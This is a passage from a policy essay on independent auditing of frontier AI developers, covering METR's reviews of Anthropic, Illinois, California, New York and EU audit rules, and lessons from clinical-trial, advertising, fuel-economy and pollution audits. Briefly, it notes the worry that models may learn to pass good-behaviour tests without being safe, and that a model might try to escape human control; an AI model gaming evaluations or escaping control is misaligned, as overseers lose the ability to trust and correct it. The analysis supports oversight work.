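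METR wrote in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR could have afforded the $400,000 in credits, which came to less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in new funding commitments it reported in August for a six-month period. But paying for them would not have removed the pressure to stay on good terms with companies, because METR can't buy access and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next.

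### Better terms, and what still limits auditors

Anthropic offered METR stronger terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the contents. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators may not own Anthropic shares or take funding from the company.

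METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Withholding customer data protects users' privacy, but it also prevents METR from tracing a figure about how the public uses Claude back to the underlying conversations. Of the two worked examples, METR could probably trace the one about code but not the one about customers.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is at that level, although Anthropic may expand its rights later. Caution makes sense for this subject, but readers will not know what SecureBio would have published without that requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which some experts consider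 a threat to the reviewers' independence.

Few people can do this work, although the shortage may be less severe than it looks. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer a few closely related questions at one company. At that rate, assessing four areas of risk at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or roughly a dozen people working for a year. Repeating it every quarter would take about 50 people. A full audit would take more work, since METR did not trace each figure to its source. Auditors must also understand how companies train models and secure their systems, and people with those skills can probably earn more at the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, which would protect independence but shrink the pool further. They also suggest accrediting auditors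 and creating a body to supervise them.

Every outsider with access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer can fairly demand tight security before sharing its secrets, but small audit firms may struggle to afford it.

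Audits also go out of date quickly. METR published its review of the August risk report on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had by then finished training at least two more internal models. METR made up for much of the delay by studying current data alongside the old report, which it could do only because Anthropic allowed it.

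The most basic objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to pass them.

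Her argument is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but much weaker against one who checks whether a developer published all five of its test runs. The second auditor can use computing logs and doesn't need a theory of how AI might escape control. METR's May review falls between these two cases. The reviewers had no agreed measure of danger, but they could still tell that a small, badly framed staff survey was poor support for Anthropic's conclusion.

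## Which laws require or organise independent audits?

METR could study records at Anthropic and OpenAI only because those companies agreed. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other US state does. California and New York both considered the same requirement and dropped it, and California has since set up a voluntary scheme. A draft bill in Congress could override the Illinois law before the first audit. In the European Union, officials can demand records and test models themselves.

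### How California and New York dropped audits

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. The start date changed as the bill progressed, with audits beginning in 2028 under the amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* and on January 1, 2026 under the text in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. Newsom objected to the bill's general approach rather than to audits in particular. His veto message supported safety protocols and enforceable consequences but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

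In July 2025 an Assembly committee added annual audits to the bill's successor, SB 53, which would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee presented the audits as a way to carry out the California frontier AI report's recommendations on third-party assessment. It delayed their start until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

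The audit duty stayed in the bill for less than two months. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the amendments of September 5 removed it and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, took whistleblower protection away from contractors, and made assessments of internal-use risk confidential. Lawmakers therefore weakened liability when they removed the audit duty, rather than strengthening it in exchange.

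The legislature's analysis gives no reason for removing the audit requirement. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. After the audit requirement was removed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers changed it further. They objected to the size of the penalties, the reporting deadlines and the exemption of smaller companies.

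Opponents argued against audits more openly in New York. An early version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required an annual audit from the day the act took effect. According to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, technology trade associations and free-market groups told lawmakers that the audits and other reviews would cause "considerable friction and delay" and keep new companies out of the market. Neither point was strong against the audits themselves, because no release had to wait for an audit and the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

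New York's lawmakers nevertheless removed the audit duty before they passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul's later rewrite didn't restore it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The rewrite also replaced much of the remaining text with California's, and so dropped an earlier duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have helped any future auditor. Developers now have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, but they don't have to use any.

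In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) to bring back outside checks. A verifier hired by the developer would report each year on whether the developer had followed its safety framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk, to the public or to officials, were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. No other state measure on frontier AI provides for such a direct outside check of what a company has published.

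### The Illinois audit

In February 2025, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill to require a yearly third-party report on each developer's compliance with its safety protocol (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, 2025). He later became the main House sponsor of SB 315, which the Senate passed by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

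The act published by the Illinois General Assembly requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to carry out an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

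These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but leave some others. The developer chooses its auditor without state approval and can hire a different one the following year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient, even when the fee is fixed. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing company, but if one of its employees owns shares in the developer, the act appears to require only that the audit report disclose the conflict. The act also sets no waiting period for people who move between the two companies.

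Auditors will have a legal right to access, whereas METR had to negotiate for it. The developer must give them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or permission to run the models. A developer might argue that "materials" means only documents, though a court could well find that an auditor needs more.

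The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority
- the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor managed those conflicts
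- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

Staufer and colleagues found that voluntary evaluation reports rarely described the evaluators' access or conflicts of interest. The requirements on conflicts, methods and information should fill some of the gaps in such reports.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report itself, but the developer can still redact trade secrets and other sensitive material. New York's early bill would have given officials a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. An Illinois auditor might therefore describe a serious problem in a passage that officials can't read without opening an investigation.

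The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer could hire its first auditor in 2028 and receive the report in 2029.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless or false report, although other laws might apply. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the process. Such use of the reports is a drawback for developers, but it could make liability more effective, since an attorney general would no longer have to wait for a whistleblower or a public accident.

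### Could the audit expose a false test score?

An audit of compliance with "this Section" could cover test scores that concern catastrophic risk. Section 10 of the act requires developers to follow a safety framework and publish transparency reports, and it also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section therefore has to consider whether the developer made such statements.

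The audit has to cover Section 10, which goes well beyond the framework despite its heading, "Frontier AI framework". It doesn't have to cover the duty to report safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Two law firms have described the audit in ways that don't exactly match this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as covering the act's framework requirements, while Cooley describes it as covering the whole act.

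In the earlier example, a developer published a score just below its own threshold for extra safeguards and left out four higher runs. An Illinois auditor could report this as a misleading statement. If the model's true ability was above the threshold and the developer had not added the safeguards, the auditor could also report a failure to follow the framework.

However, the act doesn't tell auditors to trace figures to the logs or repeat any tests. A less thorough auditor might confirm that the transparency report contained all the required summaries, review the developer's procedures and conclude that the developer had substantially complied. Auditors must work to "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting. These standards cover matters such as planning and evidence, but not how to check whether a test of a model's abilities was sound. Developers also don't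 have to keep their test logs, which could be gone by the time the auditor arrives.

Honest mistakes may also go unreported, because a wrong figure doesn't break the ban if the developer published it reasonably and in good faith, and the auditor wouldn't have to list it as a deviation. Gounardes's bill has no such exception, so a verifier in New York would have to report the inconsistency whatever the reason. Neither measure would cover a score on medical questions or a figure for weekly users, since these have little to do with catastrophic risk.

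### California's voluntary scheme

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that organise AI auditing without requiring anyone to buy an audit. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text specifies that the law does not require developers "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

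The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write rules on how organisations apply for designation, which ones qualify and how designation is withdrawn. The deadline in the act is for these rules, so the first designations could come later, although TNW reported that the state must certify organisations by that date. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but won't have to report what they found at any developer.

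An earlier version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change was probably wise, because private certifiers competing for clients would have been selling protection from lawsuits, but it leaves developers with less reason to pay for an audit.

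The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. It requires the state to open a public register by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR would probably have to register to check whether a developer had the controls that SB 53 requires, but not to test a model for dangerous abilities.

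Registered auditors can't review their own work, and they must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. Their audit report must describe any important gaps in the access or evidence they were given. It goes to the company that ordered the audit, which doesn't have to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are treated as meeting many of these requirements. Lawmakers dropped a rule that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year afterwards.

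| | Illinois SB 315 | New York S. 10373 (bill) | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must developers hire an auditor?** | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, every year | No |
| **State approval of auditors** | None | Accreditation, compulsory from 2029 | Registration, compulsory from 2029 |
| **Staff moving between auditor and developer** | No limit | State could impose a waiting period | No job talks during an audit; a 12-month wait before auditing work one was responsible for at a former employer |
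| **Published claims** | Covered through the ban on misleading statements | Verifier must compare them with its findings | Covered only if the client asks |
| **Who publishes the results** | Developer, within 30 days of receiving the report | Verifier, in a summary within 60 days of completing the report | Nobody has to |

California is writing audit standards but does not require audits. Auditors in Illinois could use those standards, because the law there requires audits but sets few detailed standards. California's criteria are due on the day the first Illinois audits can begin, however, so they may come too late for the first round. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the California laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

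### The European Union

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. If they found none, they have to account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it after offering terms that few evaluators would accept. The commitment doesn't require the evaluators to examine the company's records.

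The AI Office can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance, which could include test logs. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access, including to the source code if necessary, and risks a fine if it refuses. In a single case, these powers could allow a more thorough audit than the one in Illinois. But the office decides when to use them, and annual inspections are not required.

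Since June 1, 2026, the office has had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. At least 80% must come from the EU or associated European countries, and no country can have more than three, TNW reported. The panel can issue a formal alert when a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, which gives the Commission grounds to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. Without such a request, an expert who doubted a published score would have no way to see the evidence behind it.

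The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an audit of usage data. According to Cooley, it requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits. The audits cover the act's main duties, including publishing user numbers, but not tests of what an AI model can do.

### Federal proposals

Illinois allows a developer to follow a federal regime instead of the state's, but only if that regime also requires independent audits that are at least as strict. Morrison Foerster points out that the equivalent provisions in California and New York have no such condition. But the condition would matter little if Congress overrode the state laws.

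In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Law360's summary mentions no role for outside evaluators. If Congress passed such a ban early in 2027 and it covered the Illinois act, the state could not enforce its audit requirement until early 2030, two years after the planned start.

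Some developers also want national rules. In a 2025 letter supporting SB 53, reproduced by the California Legislature, Anthropic wrote that frontier AI safety is ideally handled federally instead of through a patchwork of state rules, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed. None of the SB 53 requirements it praised involved an outside auditor.

OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally and called California's new laws a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reported. A national requirement would spare developers from separate state rules. But it could replace the Illinois audit with something less demanding if "technical assessments" meant only testing the models and not also inspecting the company's records.

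## What happened in other industries that relied on penalties, audits or both?

Regulators in other industries have tried most of the arrangements that lawmakers are considering for AI. Drug researchers face fines for hiding results, carmakers test their own cars under the supervision of a government laboratory, and factories in India hire the auditors who measure their pollution. None of these cases exactly matches that of an AI developer, but the failures in several of them are well documented.

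### Clinical trials and the fines that nobody imposed

In the United States, a 2007 law requires the organisation or person responsible for certain trials of drugs and medical devices to post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are generally due one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine violators more than $10,000 a day for each trial. Officials took another decade to settle which trials the law covered, so the first results under the clarified rule were due in January 2018.

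*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and at any point for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018. The US government did worst as a sponsor, reporting only 31.4% of its own trials on time. The study excluded trials where the register did not show clearly whether the law applied, so actual compliance was probably no better. It checked only whether results had been posted, not whether they were accurate.

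DeVito and colleagues thought that weak enforcement probably explained the poor compliance, and the record since then supports them. From 2013 to spring 2026, the FDA sent 232 preliminary notices and followed up with a formal notice eight times, but fined nobody, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The penalty column in the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* is empty. In October the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

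*Reporting bias in clinical trials* (2022) put the total fines the FDA could have imposed at more than $5 billion. The daily maximum has since risen with inflation to $14,724 per trial, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, so a sponsor that is a year late could owe about $5.4 million. When campaigners petitioned the FDA to start collecting fines, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion, Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported.

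Formal notices seem to work on the companies that receive them. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first one in 2021, had published its results in a paywalled journal but added them to the government site only when the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen submitted its missing results within the 30 days it was given, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. But few sponsors get a notice. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, and estimated that 29.6% of the trials covered by the law still had no results. The figure was 36.2% in 2019, though the two counts defined covered trials slightly differently.

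The threat of a large fine therefore did not secure compliance when sponsors had good reason to think that nobody would impose it. The FDA never imposed a fine, so the case doesn't show that fines fail.

Clinical trial sponsors must register a trial as well as report it, so anyone can see which results are missing. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford lists them publicly on its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* AI developers don't register their evaluations, so outsiders can't see when results go unpublished. A regulator that failed to punish obvious breaches would probably do worse with hidden ones.

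A state attorney general has only a handful of large AI developers to watch, all with lawyers, while the FDA has to deal with thousands of trial sponsors, many of them universities or individual doctors. State officials have also been quicker to sue OpenAI than the FDA has been to fine any sponsor. Experience helped in medicine too, since the odds of reporting trial results on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. Large AI developers will probably publish the required documents, and the harder problem will be ensuring that the documents are accurate.

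### Facebook's video figures

Listed companies that depend on advertising often report user numbers to investors. Securities law covers those numbers, but the financial audit normally doesn't. The companies also give audience figures to advertisers, who use them to decide where to spend. Facebook's figures for video advertisers were wrong for about 18 months, and the resulting lawsuit produced an unusually detailed account of how the error happened.

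Facebook told advertisers how long people watched their videos on average. It should have divided the total viewing time by the number of views. From February 2015, according to the advertisers' lawyers, Gibbs, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval and to Direct Notice of Settlement*, it counted the seconds from all views but divided by only the views that lasted at least three seconds. Suppose 100 people start a video, 60 leave after one second and 40 watch for ten, for a total of 460 seconds. The correct average is 4.6 seconds (460 ÷ 100), but Facebook's formula would give 11.5 seconds (460 ÷ 40).

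Facebook admitted the error in September 2016 and told an ad-buying agency that it had inflated average viewing times by 60% to 80%. Advertisers who sued put the figure at 150% to 900%, Fortune (2018) reported. With this formula, the size of the error depends only on the share of views that ended within three seconds. Facebook's estimate implies that roughly 38% to 44% of views were that short, and the advertisers' estimate implies 60% to 90%. A count from Facebook's logs could have shown which estimate was right, but the advertisers had no access to the logs when they bought their ads.

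The advertisers got access to Facebook's records by suing. Over three years their lawyers reviewed tens of thousands of documents, questioned 11 employees under oath and inspected Facebook's source code three times. The advertisers alleged that Facebook had known about the problem since early 2015. Facebook replied that it had made an innocent mistake, which it corrected soon after finding it, and that the figures did not affect its prices. It agreed to pay $40 million to settle, which Gibbs and colleagues estimated was up to 40% of what the advertisers could realistically have won. A judge gave final approval in June 2020, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms in the case. No court decided when Facebook had learned of the error.

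Facebook could already be sued for fraud, breach of contract and unfair competition when it adopted the wrong formula, but it did not catch the one-line arithmetic mistake for a year and a half. Liability did eventually get customers some of their money back, and the lawsuit forced a far more thorough check of the company's code than advertisers could have made beforehand.

Facebook then agreed to let the Media Rating Council, the American advertising industry's main auditor of audience figures, check its measurements, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Slowly Embraces MRC, Agrees To Independent Audit*. The first of three rounds ended in April 2018 and covered only the number of ads that Facebook and Instagram had served, Axios' *Facebook receives accreditation in long-awaited metrics audit* (2018) reported. A later round was to compare Facebook's video views with the council's standard,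 which requires at least half of an ad's pixels to be in view for two seconds in a row, according to AdExchanger. By February 2025 the council was renewing its accreditation of a count of video ads that played for two continuous seconds (Media Rating Council, 2025). Facebook's earlier error was in a different measure, average viewing time, so a successful audit may not cover the figure that a company got wrong.

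An audit like this depends on customers who care about the number. Advertisers pay according to audience size and can move their budgets to a rival that accepts an audit. Hardly anyone buys a chatbot subscription because of the company's estimate of how many users are in crisis, so developers face little commercial pressure to have that estimate checked. The council also had an agreed definition of what counts as a view. An auditor of Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its AI research would first need a definition of "leads" that other developers accepted.

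### Fuel economy and spot checks

Carmakers in the United States measure their own cars' fuel economy using a federal test procedure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the results and repeats about 15% to 20% of the tests in its own laboratory. This is cheaper than testing every car, and a carmaker doesn't know for certain which tests the agency will repeat.

In 2012, after drivers complained about the mileage of Hyundai cars, EPA staff found that the Hyundai Elantra got fewer miles per gallon than its rating. They widened the inquiry to other models from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. That November the two companies lowered the ratings on about 900,000 cars from model years 2011 to 2013, mostly by one or two miles per gallon, and offered to compensate owners for the extra fuel.

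Hyundai and Kia blamed procedural errors at their test operations in Korea. The government alleged that they had used favourable results instead of averaging a large number of tests, and had relied on runs aided by a tailwind. An AI developer that publishes the best of five runs on a coding test is reporting selectively in much the same way. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100 million, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, and to give up emission credits that the government valued at more than $200 million. The settlement covered about 1.2 million cars, so the penalty and the credits together cost the companies roughly $250 per car. They also promised to spend about $50 million on measures to prevent a repeat, including a separate group to oversee their tests.

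Repeating the laboratory test might not have caught Hyundai and Kia's error. In that test, the car runs on rollers, and technicians set the rollers' resistance to match the drag on a real road. They take the setting from track tests in which the car coasts down from high speed, and the carmaker normally supplies the results. Hyundai and Kia had got the track tests wrong, so anyone who used their results in the laboratory would have reproduced the inflated rating. Someone who repeats an AI test with the developer's own configuration file and automatic grader could likewise reproduce an inflated score.

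The lesson for AI is that self-reporting can work tolerably well if a regulator repeats a sample of the measurements from the beginning and a serious penalty follows when the results don't match. Even so, the inflated ratings reached customers for more than one model year, and drivers' complaints helped expose them.

AI regulators don't have the same advantages. The EPA can test the car that customers drive, and all carmakers follow one federal procedure, but AI developers choose their own tests and often run the most important ones on unreleased models. Drivers can also notice poor mileage, whereas ordinary users can't tell that a company has understated its model's knowledge of pathogens. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to run spot checks of this kind, but no American agency routinely conducts comparable checks on AI models.

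### Gujarat, where regulators changed who paid the auditor

The best evidence on how to design an audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that exceeded pollution limits.

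The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Plants could shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

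The researchers worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system, which ran for two years. For those plants:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it
- the auditor's fee came from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees
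- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones

The accuracy bonus was fairly small. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee did not change.

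The researchers also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, without telling the auditors or the board, to check how honestly auditors reported under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors who decided on a reading in advance would be expected to choose one in that range, because a reading far below the limit would look odd and one above it could bring a penalty. Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points.

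Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's work in the two groups. The reform therefore did more than attract more honest people. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution accurately but had little reason to do so under the old system.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the board reserving its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst readings. Accurate audits mattered to the plants because the regulator was prepared to act on them, and they might have changed nothing if the board had behaved like the FDA.

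The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so the researchers can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

The warning deserves attention, but the Illinois audit looks worryingly like the old Gujarat system. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody will repeat a sample of the auditor's work. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's certification of auditors and its limit on how many years in a row an auditor can examine the same company. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies and auditors to explore other ways of paying for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine.

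Copying the Gujarat reform for AI would be difficult. The state had 42 certified audit firms to assign in the first year, and any of them could measure sulphur dioxide at a chimney. Far fewer organisations could audit a frontier developer. In Gujarat, an engineering college could return to a plant ten days after an audit and expect roughly the same emissions, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A repeat check would therefore have to use saved copies of the model and its logs.

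A state could still adopt part of the reform by collecting the audit fees itself, picking the auditor from a short approved list, and having a second team recheck a few of the figures. This would not need many people, since there are only five or so developers to cover.

### Audits with little force behind them

New York City's law on hiring software shows that an audit requirement can easily have almost no effect. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

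The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. An employer that skips the audit can be fined up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

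Researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society published a study of compliance in 2024. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in hiring decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. A company with no audit may have broken the law, concluded that its software was exempt, or not used any such software at all.

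Enforcement relied mostly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department in charge had received two complaints about the software in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that software was involved, let alone that an audit is missing. Shen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with AI training data, because it may take a worker or supplier who happens to know that a developer's description is wrong to prompt a check.

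Large AI developers could not avoid notice so easily, because they have to register with Illinois and a missing audit would be obvious. The risk in Illinois is that every developer produces reports that contain little information. New York City's law at least specifies which ratio auditors must calculate.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison here because it applies broad duties to a small number of very large companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Its independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit's subject in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

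The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors had to decide whether platforms had met duties such as taking reasonable steps to reduce risks to elections and to users' mental health. They had few agreed benchmarks, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same platform. Auditors of AI safety frameworks will face the same problem whenever a developer has promised "appropriate" testing.

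An unfavourable audit under the act doesn't trigger a penalty by itself. The company has a month to set out how it will respond, and it can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the underlying duties, but it has to prove the breach itself. Its first fine, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened two years earlier, before the first audits were finished. The offences included a misleading system of verification badges and a poor public database of advertisements, much of which outsiders could see for themselves.

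The audits may still have been useful, because the Commission can draw on them in later cases and some companies may have fixed problems before the auditors arrived. The Commission also gets the full report when a company publishes a redacted one, which officials in Illinois do not.

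## Can enforcement replace independent audit?

Penalties can replace audits only if developers expect to lose more from a false figure than they gain from it. The expected loss depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, and their simplest model gives a rough idea of how large penalties for AI developers would need to be.

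### When a false figure pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about average gains and losses, a false figure pays if

G > p(F + R)

Here G is the gain from the false figure, p is the chance that someone catches the company and proves the figure wrong, F is the fine, and R is other losses, such as lost customers and a fall in the share price.

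Suppose a developer could gain $20 million by overstating a safety result, perhaps because a large customer would otherwise choose a rival. If the truth came out, the developer would pay a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, and lose another $100 million. If the probability p of that happening is 5%, the expected loss is about $5 million (0.05 × $101 million), so the developer gains about $15 million on average by overstating the result. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for AI developers.

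Suppose an auditor checks the developer's figures every year and finds 60% of the false ones. The developer escapes only if the auditor misses the falsehood and nobody else exposes it, which happens 38% of the time (0.40 × 0.95). That raises p to 62% and the expected loss to about $63 million, well above the $20 million gain from lying. Without audits, F + R would have to reach $400 million for the expected loss to match that gain.

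In this example, honesty is more profitable once p exceeds about 20%, and an auditor who found only 16% of false figures would raise p to that level. The fine hardly matters, because a 5% chance of paying $1 million adds only $50,000 to the expected loss. Nearly all the deterrence comes from customers and investors, whom the law doesn't control.

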